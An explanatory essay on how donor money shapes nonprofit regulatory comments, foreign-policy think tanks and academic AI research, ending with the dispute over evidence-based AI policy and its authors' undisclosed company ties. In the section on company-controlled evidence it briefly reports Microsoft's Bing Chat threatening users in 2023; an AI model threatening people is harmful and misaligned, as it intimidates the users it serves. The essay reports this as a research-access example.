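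The Florida state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the conference filed comments that copied the utility's lobbying material word for word, and the state regulator cited them when it cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90%. The conference's director later acknowledged the money's influence, saying that the group had to side with the utilities "if we wanted the money". In 2019 the national NAACP published a warning to its branches.

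Other documents show a company choosing grant recipients whose work could benefit it. The Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, set out the benefits to Mobil of most of its grants in its 1994 budget. One grant went to a research station in Bermuda where a scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". Another went to the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, which the foundation expected to influence future environmental regulation. Neither entry suggests that Mobil asked a researcher to change a conclusion, but such funding can also put pressure on recipients. The NAACP's St Louis branch lost its support from Peabody Coal after criticising coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, much as the cardiologist Winkle lost contracts for finding side effects.

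These cases became public through leaks, court filings, and investigations by journalists and campaigners looking for misconduct, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Some of the investigators have funders who take positions on the issues. The Energy and Policy Institute, which compiled many of the utility cases, gets its funding from charities that support environmental conservation and climate action, according to Chicago Booth Review.

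### How an honest comment can mislead a regulator

Companies sometimes have a reason to hide a grant even from officials who would welcome the nonprofit's views. In a 2010 email about funding a group to defend genetically modified technologies against scientific concerns and new regulation, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, told Chicago Booth Review that the company's dealings with regulators over its weedkiller glyphosate had been professional and grounded in science.

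Concealment matters even if every nonprofit writes what it believes. Suppose an agency proposes a mortgage rule and thinks there is a 50% chance that it would stop many poor families from buying a home. Ten housing nonprofits have each formed an honest view, and each has an 80% chance of being right. One of them happened to have an analyst available and would have reported whatever it believed. It warns that the rule would stop families from buying. The agency should now put the chance at 80%, because such a warning is four times as likely if the rule is harmful as if it is harmless.

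Now suppose none of the ten can afford to comment. A bank that dislikes the rule asks each of them what it thinks and gives a worried one a grant to comment. The nonprofit sends the same honest warning. But even if the rule is harmless, each nonprofit has a 20% chance of believing it is harmful, so the bank has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of finding at least one that is worried. If the rule is harmful, the bank is almost certain to find one. The warning is therefore nearly as likely in either case, and the agency should raise its estimate that the rule is harmful only from 50% to about 53%. If the agency does not know about the bank's search, it will raise its estimate to 80%.

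A second grant makes the error worse. If the agency takes warnings from two nonprofits to be independent, it would estimate 94%, but the right figure is about 62% if the bank looked for two worried nonprofits and found them. The error arises even though nobody has lied and no nonprofit has changed its mind, because the agency treats the comments as a random sample of opinion when the bank chose which nonprofits could comment. A foundation that wanted the rule could create the opposite error by paying only nonprofits that thought it harmless.

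The example leaves out nonprofits that comment without corporate help, whose comments would dilute the effect. It also assumes that the agency takes comments at face value, which an experienced official may not. Still, it is consistent with the formal argument in an earlier version of *Hall of Mirrors*, where Bertrand and colleagues show that policy can get worse even if a grant only gives a nonprofit more money to work with. The remedy in the example is to tell the agency about the grant so that it can adjust correctly.

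Companies may also value unlikely allies because officials respond to a variety of supporters. Chicago Booth Review describes work by the political scientist Geoff Lorenz on 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. The range of interests behind a bill was a better predictor of whether a committee would consider it than lobbying spending or the number of groups involved. When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, regulators received letters of support from a homeless shelter in Louisiana and an employment agency for people with special needs in Michigan. Neither mentioned that AT&T's foundation had funded it.

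### Charitable grants in lawmakers' districts

Companies can also use charity to please legislators directly. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, by Bertrand and colleagues, counts how many of the issues a company lobbied on fell to a given member of Congress's committees. The count changes when members switch committees, so the study could track a company's giving as the same district's representative became more useful to it. When the count rose, corporate foundations gave more to charities in the district, and the companies' PACs gave more to the member. A charity with a politician on its board was also more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a comparable charity without one.

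An estimated 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated, based on a comparison of charitable grants with PAC contributions. When the number of shared issues rose by 1%, PAC contributions rose by about 0.637% and charitable grants by about 0.040%. The researchers assume that all PAC money is political, and that charitable grants would respond as strongly if they were all political too. The grants responded 6.3% as strongly (0.040 / 0.637), so the researchers infer that 6.3% of corporate charity is political. That share of the $18 billion American companies gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion.

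The 6.3% figure depends on the assumption that a committee seat raises the value of PAC money and of charity by the same proportion. If the seat raised the value of PAC money twice as much as the value of charity, the political share would double to 12.6%. Other versions of the calculation give shares as high as 15.9%, and a 2018 draft by Bertrand and colleagues put the share at 7.1%. The dollar total also depends on smaller companies, and gifts made without a foundation, following the same pattern as the largest companies' foundations.

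The 6.3% figure does not measure how much nonprofit opinion companies buy, because a grant that pleases a member of Congress may go to a food bank that never comments on a regulation. Companies may also seek helpful comments by giving to national organisations that are not tied to any one member's district. The two studies describe different uses of the same foundations, and neither gives the total amount of corporate charity with a political purpose.

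### What this implies for think tanks and AI

Think tanks were only a small part of the sample behind the 76% average, which also included churches, civil rights groups and environmental campaigns. Bertrand and colleagues found that nonprofits that do research or policy work were more likely than others to comment, but that a grant increased their commenting less. This difference in the effect of a grant was only marginally significant. If it is real, the average overstates how much a grant would affect a think tank's decision to comment. It would also be harder to test a think tank's reports for donor influence than its comments, because the donor may never publish a view on the same question.

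The data end in 2016, the year after OpenAI's founding and five years before Anthropic's, and cover only the foundations of very large companies. The study's method also would not work for Coefficient Giving, a foundation with policy goals but no parent company whose comments could be compared with its grantees'. The findings therefore cannot show whether money from AI companies or safety-minded donors changes what experts write about AI. They do give some reason to check, because the link between grants and joint commenting was stronger on rules that drew many comments and in industries dominated by a few companies. The market for advanced AI chips is also dominated by a few companies.

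Repeating the test on AI policy would require federal rules on which both companies and their grantees had commented. So far, the disputes over state AI laws and safety standards have taken place largely in Congress, the White House and state legislatures, which have no equivalent record of everyone's views on the same text.

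## Governments, weapons makers and foreign-policy think tanks

Researchers have studied foreign-policy think tanks by adding up their disclosed funding and interviewing people who give or receive it, because the think tanks' reports are hard to test the way Bertrand and colleagues tested comments on federal rules. Much of the money they have studied comes from governments and weapons makers, which have a direct stake in Washington's decisions on arms sales, alliances and wars.

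The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint, runs a Think Tank Funding Tracker covering the top 75 foreign-policy think tanks in the United States. The institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* puts their combined 2024 income from foreign governments at over $25 million and from Pentagon contractors at $7 million. Canada gave the most of any government ($4.4 million), followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan ($3.1 million each). The weapons maker Northrop Grumman gave $1.1 million. The Atlantic Council received $2.53 million from contractors, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received $1.42 million.

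The true totals are higher, because about 40% of the think tanks disclose no donors and many others publish only a range for each gift, in which case Quincy's researchers count the bottom of the range. In The Signal's *A ‘known unknown’* (2025), Ben Freeman, who helped create the tracker, points out that a gift listed as "$250,000 and up" could be $500,000 or $5 million. Still, the disclosed $32 million is only about a third of what the Brookings Institution, one of the largest think tanks, spends in a year.

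The tracker covers money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. It leaves out private foundations and individuals, and it has no category for technology companies, although IBM and Palantir count as contractors. It therefore cannot show what Nvidia or Coefficient Giving pays to think tanks that write about chip exports. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* explains that the institute lacked the resources to track every donor, and that these three categories suited its aim of exposing "an overly militarized American foreign policy". They also exclude the kind of donor that funds Quincy, which started with money from the philanthropists George Soros and Charles Koch, who usually back opposite sides in American politics.

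When Quincy announced the 2024 figures, it suggested that the money "might explain" why so many think tanks supported the war on Iran that began in February 2026. The figures cannot support this. Quincy accuses the American Enterprise Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy of promoting the war while hiding their donors, so its tracker has no donations to compare with their views. Quincy's own brief says that the American Enterprise Institute and the Washington Institute have policies against taking foreign government money, and concedes that nothing in the data implies causation.

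### What grant managers and analysts told interviewers

Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined whether funding affects research on nuclear weapons. They first checked the donor lists of 45 leading think tanks around the world for companies that build nuclear weapon systems and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Effectively all of the think tanks had such donors, with 58% listing the companies and 91% listing the governments. The government category is very broad, since it includes every member of NATO, and a small grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts as much as a large one from a missile manufacturer. Because practically every think tank had such donors, there was no unfunded group for comparison.

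Egeland and Pelopidas therefore interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine were current or former think tank staff, fellows or directors. The other four had managed grants for two governments, a defence contractor and a foundation. Quincy's brief overstates the number of interviewees as "dozens".

The grant manager at the defence contractor had little interest in the research and went elsewhere for serious analysis. The manager said the company funded think tanks to improve its brand, and in the hope that recipients would hesitate to contradict its interests. A former manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state called funding potential critics "a good option" for a government that wants to avoid a debate. Another had worked for the foreign ministry of a country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons, and said the ministry tried to draw attention away from the 2017 treaty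 banning nuclear weapons by backing experts who favoured gradual arms control. The ministry influenced recipients mainly through the threat of refusing their next grant.

All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to censoring themselves. When asked whether they had avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one replied "all the time". They usually dropped the topic or softened the language, and few described reversing a conclusion. Analysts had reason to be careful with minor donors too, because a think tank may need even a small grant to keep a member of staff.

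Direct censorship was rarer. One senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, and said the director had blamed pressure from its main funder. Another analyst had worked at a think tank that closed when its largest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew. The analyst was certain the government objected to the think tank's critical work on nuclear deterrence. Managers told a third analyst early on to avoid the analyst's own area of expertise because a big funder found it controversial.

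Some interviewees disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought it protected intellectual freedom, but another complained that satisfying several donors at once meant diluting every argument until it was banal. An analyst whose think tank had close ties to its main funder felt fairly secure because the funder could not easily withdraw the money.

Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that funders influence research more through selection than through self-censorship and cancelled projects. Funders decide which questions get asked and which experts can make a living in the field, and those experts may sincerely believe everything they write. Younger analysts then train among these experts, much as newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation copied the researchers who ran the most trials. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote a report on CNAS and the defence industry, similarly argued in *New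 study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) that a think tank hardly needs censorship if it hires only people who share the censor's views. The article appeared in Responsible Statecraft, Quincy's online magazine.

The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, because the grant managers described their own conduct and had little to gain by making it sound worse. But 13 people cannot show how common the practices are, especially as some interviewees were recommended by others, and people unhappy with a field may well recommend others who feel the same. Egeland and Pelopidas did not intend the sample to be representative, and they say their evidence makes the idea plausible but does not prove it.

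They also left out donors that want to abolish nuclear weapons, saying that those donors give far less. The study therefore cannot show whether researchers with such funding avoid topics that would upset their funders. The European Research Council funded the study. In *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas say that their research programme in Paris refuses money from stakeholders in nuclear weapons.

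### The Emirati ambassador and three think tanks

Leaked documents can show how a donor and a think tank dealt with each other over a particular text. In 2017, hackers gave journalists several such documents from the private email account of Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington.

One set of emails showed that the Atlantic Council had let Otaiba comment on a draft report about US policy towards Iran, a rival of the UAE. Barry Pavel, who ran the council's security centre at the time, defended the practice, saying that the council collects opinions from its corporate and government partners and passes them to authors, and that other donors had reviewed the same draft. The author accepted some of Otaiba's smaller changes but kept her main argument. On that account, Otaiba's comments had little influence on this report. But outside critics of the UAE presumably had no chance to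 comment, and an author who knows that a donor will read the draft may leave things out before sending it.

The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017) describes a July 2016 invoice charging the UAE's embassy $250,000 for a CNAS study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles and large drones. The Obama administration had blocked some weapons sales to the UAE because of the agreement. CNAS delivered a private study in February 2017, and Otaiba replied that it would "help push the debate in the right direction". In June CNAS published a paper with the same conclusions, arguing that American reluctance to sell drones was harming American interests.

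CNAS confirmed the payment. Its spokesman said that the money also supported a drone project already under way, and that the scholars expressed their own views and kept full control of the content. If that is true, the embassy may have selected experts who were likely to agree with it. The emails do not show whether it did, because they do not record what the scholars thought before the embassy approached them. CNAS names the embassy as a donor on its website, but a reader of the public paper could not learn from that list alone that the embassy had already paid for a private version.

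The third case is a statement by the Center for American Progress (CAP) on the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents in October 2018. CAP, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, had received more than $500,000 a year from the UAE, Saudi Arabia's closest ally. According to The Intercept's *Amid Internal Investigation Over Leaks to Media, the Center for American Progress* (2019), CAP's first draft called for specific consequences for Saudi Arabia. Brian Katulis, a Gulf expert at CAP who was close to Otaiba, objected to the consequences in an email exchange with colleagues. CAP dropped them and asked the government to take "additional steps to reassess" its relationship with Saudi Arabia. The Intercept relied on people who described the emails, which it did not publish.

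Later accounts, including Quincy's, make the final statement sound weaker than it was. The Center for American Progress' *Saudi Arabia Must Be Held Accountable for the Alleged Murder* condemned the killing, asked the Trump administration to hold the Saudi government accountable, criticised Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman by name, and urged the Treasury secretary to withdraw from an investment conference in Riyadh. The Center's later statement, *Congress Must Hold Saudi Arabia Accountable*, called for "real consequences" for the murder and an end to US military support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, in which the UAE was also fighting.

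Katulis may have objected because of the grant, a friendship with the ambassador, or a sincere view of American interests in the Gulf. CAP fired two employees after investigating the leak, though it denied firing anyone for leaking or whistleblowing. One of the two had praised the published statement on Twitter. CAP later stopped taking money from the UAE (Clifton and Freeman 2021, *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*).

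### The argument from reputation

One of think tanks' two main answers to this evidence is that donors choose experts who already agree with them. A weapons maker, for example, supports experts who already favour a strong military, so it has no need to change their minds. This may often be true, and if so, those experts have not sold their opinions. But Egeland and Pelopidas regard this kind of selection as the larger problem, so think tanks that give this answer concede much of the two researchers' case.

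The other answer is that experts who change their conclusions to suit funders would lose the reputation they depend on. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* made this argument after The New York Times reported in 2014 on foreign grants to think tanks. It calls reputation a think tank's most important asset, too valuable to risk for a single donor. It adds that think tanks have internal rules to protect research and many donors with competing interests, and that scholars at the same institution often recommend opposite policies. The institute is itself a think tank, so it has a stake in the argument.

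The best evidence for the reputation argument comes from film criticism. News Corp. owned both the film studio 20th Century Fox and newspapers that reviewed its films, such as the New York Post. Time Warner owned both Warner Bros. and Time magazine. A generous review could sell tickets for the parent company. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) collected about 540,000 reviews of films released between 1985 and 2010 and compared 12 outlets that shared an owner with a studio with 324 that did not.

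News Corp. outlets rated Fox's films higher than other studios' films, which could reflect either bias or a taste for the sort of film that Fox makes. To separate the two, DellaVigna and Hermle used viewers' ratings from Netflix and two other services to find, for each Fox or Warner film, the ten films from other studios that appealed most to the same viewers. They then checked whether the outlets favoured their owner's films over these matches by more than independent outlets did.

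On a 100-point scale, the estimated bias in film ratings was −0.2 points for News Corp. and zero for Time Warner. The data rule out a bias above 1.9 points for News Corp. An extra star on a four-star scale is worth 25 points, so a 1.9-point bias would equal one undeserved star in every 13 films. According to Good Authority, a political science site, an early draft had reported mild bias.

DellaVigna and Hermle also looked for bias by omission, which is what most of the nuclear analysts admitted to. An outlet could help its owner's studio by reviewing the good films and ignoring the bad ones. Omission is usually impossible to measure because nobody has a list of everything a journalist chose not to cover, but the full list of films is public. They found no systematic sign of this bias. The review site Rotten Tomatoes, which News Corp. owned from 2005 to 2010, did not favour Fox films either,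 even though few users would have known who owned it.

To estimate what this honesty cost, DellaVigna and Hermle assumed that an extra star persuades 1% of readers to see a film. The New York Post has about 500,000 readers, so an extra star would bring in 5,000 people, each worth about $8 to the studio, or $40,000 per film. Over the 448 Fox films released since 1993, the Post's honest reviews would have cost News Corp about $18 million. They infer that the Post's reputation was worth more than that.

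This inference assumes that the critics held back to protect their reputations. In the published version, DellaVigna and Hermle (2017) offer how conglomerates are organised and the low returns to bias as two other possible reasons. A critic at the Post earned nothing when Fox sold more tickets. If the critics had no reason to help Fox, their fairness is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if they had stood to gain.

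Policy experts work under different conditions from film critics. Hundreds of critics review the same film in the same week, and any reader can see it. If a think tank publishes a report on whether to sell drones to the UAE, there may be no similar report to compare it with, and a reader cannot easily check its prediction about the Gulf in ten years. A grant also goes straight into the think tank's budget and may pay the author's salary.

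DellaVigna and Hermle cite both differences to explain why studies of advertising did find bias. Earlier researchers had shown that media outlets skewed their coverage of mutual funds and government scandals to earn advertising revenue. Advertisers pay the outlet directly, and readers find it hard to compare coverage of such subjects across outlets. Think tank grants resemble advertising in both ways, so the advertising studies are probably a better guide to them than the film study. A think tank's concern for its reputation may also encourage bias as well as restrain it, because it needs a good name with its donors as well as its readers. The grant manager who threatened to withhold future money was relying on the think tank's need to keep its donors' favor.

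In the film study, News Corp. outlets appeared to favour Fox films in the raw ratings, but the gap disappeared once DellaVigna and Hermle accounted for shared taste. A think tank that takes money from weapons makers and supports arms sales might likewise have supported those sales without the money.

### Comparing donors with positions

Quantitative studies of think tanks have so far made only simple comparisons of donors and positions. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, a Quincy brief, Freeman (2023) examined press coverage of American arms and the war in Ukraine and found that news outlets cited think tanks with defence industry money about seven times as often as those without it. Freeman also found a clear correlation between that money and recommendations that would benefit the donors, but did not try to establish cause. The gap in citations could also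 reflect size, since large think tanks attract more journalists and more donors.

Researchers who traced nuclear industry money to think tanks wrote in Responsible Statecraft (2021) that they did not know how the money had affected the think tanks' work, partly because few think tanks disclose who paid for a particular programme or report. Perez (2023), in *The control of the policy advice industry*, studied how much control funders have over think tanks through their boards, rather than what the think tanks conclude.

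None of these studies isolates the effect of money on a think tank's positions. That would require funding that changed for reasons unrelated to what the think tank had been writing. The MacArthur Foundation may have supplied such a change in 2021, when it announced that it would stop funding nuclear policy work because it thought the grants had achieved too little. It had been one of only two large foundations funding that work. If its former grantees kept the same authors but became friendlier to nuclear deterrence than similar think tanks that had never depended on MacArthur, that would be evidence of influence. If authors with different views replaced the old ones, that would point to selection. A researcher could make the same comparison with a foundation that stopped funding AI policy, provided the think tanks disclosed which programmes had relied on its money.

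## Technology company money in academic AI research

Industry ties are easier to trace in academic papers than in think tank reports, because authors list their employers and usually thank their funders. Researchers have used this information to measure companies' involvement in AI research. Their counts cover who works for companies, who takes company money and whose papers other researchers cite, but not whether funded and unfunded researchers reach different conclusions about AI's risks or regulation.

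### Employers, funders and citations

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They matched each author's listed employer against company names such as Meta and abbreviations such as "Ltd", and counted a conflict of interest if at least one author worked for a company. By this measure, 27.65% of the papers had one. The share stayed below a quarter between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, the share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops.

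About nine in ten of these papers also had an author from outside industry, so the figure mostly reflects collaboration. Readers can see an engineer's employer on the first page, but a professor who consults for Google and lists only a university counts as independent. The field's professional association does not require conference authors to disclose such ties, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox for them to the submission form.

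*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines funding rather than employment, using the funders named in the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Despite its title, it counts any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, whatever its size. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

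| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with none. These percentages exaggerate the gap. Each is a group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which favours small groups, and the company-funded group is the smallest. An h-index of 10 means that ten papers have at least ten citations each. If every paper had ten citations, a group of ten papers and a group of a hundred would both have an h-index of 10, which is 100% of the first group but only 10% of the second. Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median company-funded paper still has about twice as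 many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding.

Money may not be why company-funded papers are cited more. Companies may fund laboratories that are already prominent, and they release widely cited tools, such as Meta's machine learning library PyTorch. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of only 0.133 between funding type and citations. They interpret this as 13.3% of the variation, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%. The other differences they found are also small. Company-funded papers cite work that is, on average, about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cite. They also tend to cite other company-funded papers, but papers in the other two groups have a stronger tendency to cite their own group.

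An older study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), reviewed papers on a topic closer to policy. It found that 10 of the 17 position papers on AI's ethical and social impact in the journals Nature and Science had an author with a past or present financial tie to a large technology company. A consulting job that ended years earlier counted as much as a current grant. The figure measures how common such ties were among people writing about AI ethics, but not whether the ties affected what they wrote.

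### Tests of topics and positions

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for jobs, grants or joint work linking the papers' 1,210 authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

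The team then sorted the papers into five topics by comparing their references. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often consists of experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how information spreads through the platforms themselves. Industrial distraction would produce this pattern. If companies had no bearing on what researchers study, papers with ties should be about equally common in every topic.

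The team could not tell whether selection or influence had produced the pattern. They also compared topics, not findings, so two studies of the same algorithm could reach opposite conclusions without affecting the result. They defined a tie broadly, so a scholar who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee has one even when writing about the platform X. But public records miss many ties. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them appeared in public data. They have not released the dataset because it would identify individuals, so nobody else can easily check the count. They do disclose their own ties, including Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

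Accusations about the influence of money are common in competition economics, but few have been tested. Jonathan Kanter complained of a "crisis of expertise" in a speech on the subject (*Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*) when he ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Some Australian competition specialists replied that the charge did not fit their country, where economists also work for the regulator, according to the Australian magazine Inside Story.

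The best-known count, Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, lists 329 papers on policy questions such as antitrust and privacy that had direct or indirect Google funding. Of the 179 with direct funding, 85 did not acknowledge it. *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers* (Vanian, 2017) repeated the conclusion that the company had paid for support. The list cannot show this without a comparison set of unfunded papers on the same questions, because many economists oppose breaking up large companies without being paid to. Google's rival Oracle said in 2016 that it was one of the project's funders.

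After the 2008 financial crisis, Gerald Epstein and Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth studied two groups of economists who had proposed financial reforms. Most of the economists had affiliations with private financial institutions, and few disclosed them. According to The Baseline Scenario, an economics blog, the study found no strong relationship between these affiliations and the economists' positions. The blog adds that the sample was small and that members of the groups mostly agreed with one another, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

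Nobody appears to have run even this simple comparison on AI researchers' views of regulation. Bosten and Kleinberg propose the better design of comparing a researcher's work before and after joining a company. Bertrand and colleagues used timing in a similar way to study nonprofits. For AI policy, a study could compare the open letters a researcher signed, or the comments they sent to a legislature, before and after the move.

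### When a company controls the evidence

Scientists can buy and test a soft drink without the manufacturer's help, but they usually need a social media company's data to study its platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in a 2025 article on industry influence that control of this data lets technology companies shape research in ways that would not appear in any list of grants.

Technology companies keep some evidence private. Their staff usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish, so outsiders learn of unwelcome findings mainly through leaks. Documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook in 2021 included internal research on Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. There are similar gaps in AI. For example, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened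 some users in February 2023, the company never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind this behaviour.

A company that shares data can still withhold the most important part. Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenagers through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes research transparency, but the laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's research had found that 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories cannot repeat that comparison. Preregistration does not solve this problem, because a company can examine the data privately before it decides whether to invite academics to register a study.

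The company can also change the product during an experiment. In its 2020 election study with academics, Meta tested the effect of showing users posts in chronological order instead of the order its algorithm chose. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the same period. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, says that one of these measures boosted reliable news and so changed the algorithm that the experiment used as its baseline. The published comparison therefore probably made the normal algorithm look better than it was. Meta told Science that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time.

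The two studies also used different rules for statistical significance. Meta's researchers counted an improvement in well-being as significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real effect, was below 0.1. The election researchers used a stricter rule that corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so they reported no significant effect. Even the corrected figure would have been significant under the 0.1 threshold. The stricter rule is good practice, and its use does not suggest that anybody wanted to hide the result. But the difference in rules makes the company look better when the two studies are compared.

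Nearly all of these cases involve social media, and access to AI models differs in some respects. Researchers can download some models and run them on their own computers, and no company can stop them. The most capable models are usually available only through the developer's online service, and many developers' terms forbid users to bypass the safeguards, which a study of misuse has to attempt. A company can also change or withdraw a model before anyone repeats an experiment. Only the developer has full records of how people use it. Academics who depend on this access may not have received any money from the company, so they would count as independent in tallies based on grants and employers.

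### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) cited the debate over the bill as a sign that experts lacked a shared view of the evidence. Its 17 authors, including some of the best known in the field, argued that "highly committal" policies should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the paper's date and also appealed to evidence and science.

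Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also called for more transparency from developers, early warning systems and a blueprint matching possible developments in AI to policy responses. They suggested that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks and that a registry of capable models might be useful. They objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds in existing rules that apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

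Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that this approach could prevent governments from getting the evidence it demands. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They argue that weak evidence may justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to adopt reporting rules quickly because those rules produce evidence. On this view, an imperfect computing threshold does little damage if the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork for companies.

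Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "highly committal," which Bommasani and colleagues never define. The two papers are fairly close if the term means bans and heavy liability, but they conflict directly if it includes compulsory registration. Casper and colleagues accept that reports could later lead to stricter rules or lawsuits, a possibility that gives developers a reason to resist even cheap paperwork.

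The paper listed all 17 authors by university or research institute, but Casper and colleagues identified company ties for five of them. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). Future rules could affect all of these companies, and they could benefit if strong regulation had to wait for more evidence. A legislative aide who saw only academic affiliations on the first page might have taken the paper as disinterested advice. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* describes a survey experiment in which readers discounted economics papers by 28% on average when they knew about a conflict of interest.

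Casper and colleagues go further, calling the ties "conveniently hidden" and comparing the argument with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. The ties were discoverable, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can serve an industry, but not that this one did. Twelve authors who were not on Casper and colleagues' list signed the same text. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, had already argued in a book that there is no past data on which to base estimates of extreme AI risk. The five listed authors may have shaped the wording or may only have agreed with it, and the published record cannot settle which. Casper and colleagues favour regulation themselves, and in their acknowledgments they thank two of the paper's authors for discussions but name no funder.

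In October 2024 the policy paper gained a note in response to the omission, saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the paper reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so readers could not judge how serious any conflicts were. In July 2025 all 17 authors and three others published a follow-up article in Science, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* summarises. The article's acknowledgments named companies, including those of Li, Liang and Stoica. They also revealed ties outside Casper and colleagues' five, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta, though some of these may have begun after 2024.

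The follow-up was also clearer about regulation. It recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The group still had company ties, which evidently did not stop it from supporting rules that would burden companies. Neither the 2024 omission nor the later change in emphasis shows how the ties affected the argument. The disclosure was probably fuller partly because Science requires authors to declare competing interests, while the 2024 paper had no journal editor to ask for them.

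*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) is a Brookings paper on whether a few companies will dominate AI. It begins with a short notice saying that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon support Brookings and that donations did not influence the findings. Readers cannot check the claim about influence, but they can see who had a stake.

### What companies contribute

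Universities would struggle to do much AI research without companies. Google researchers produced BERT, a language model that much later work built on, and RoBERTa, a collaboration between a company and a university, improved on it. Companies can pay for computing that few universities can afford. They also have data on millions of users, and only they can run an experiment across a whole platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the strongest critics of industry influence, do not want to separate academia from companies. They say collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise obtain and helps their ideas reach products.

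Excluding everyone with company ties would also remove much of the expertise. In the 2026 study of social media research, only 21% of authors had a tie, but almost all of those with six or more papers in the leading journals did. Companies may seek out the best researchers, or company data and money may help researchers publish in the leading journals. If the second explanation is right, some of the expertise that would be lost came from company support.

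Experience inside a company is most useful on practical questions. A founder of Databricks or Together AI is likely to know what it costs to document a model and which tests a developer can run before release. That experience is much less useful for deciding how much evidence a government should have before it acts, because the answer depends on how society weighs the harm of a needless rule against the harm of a late one. Bommasani and colleagues' paper addressed both kinds of question, and on the second, the five authors with company ties had a financial stake but no special expertise.

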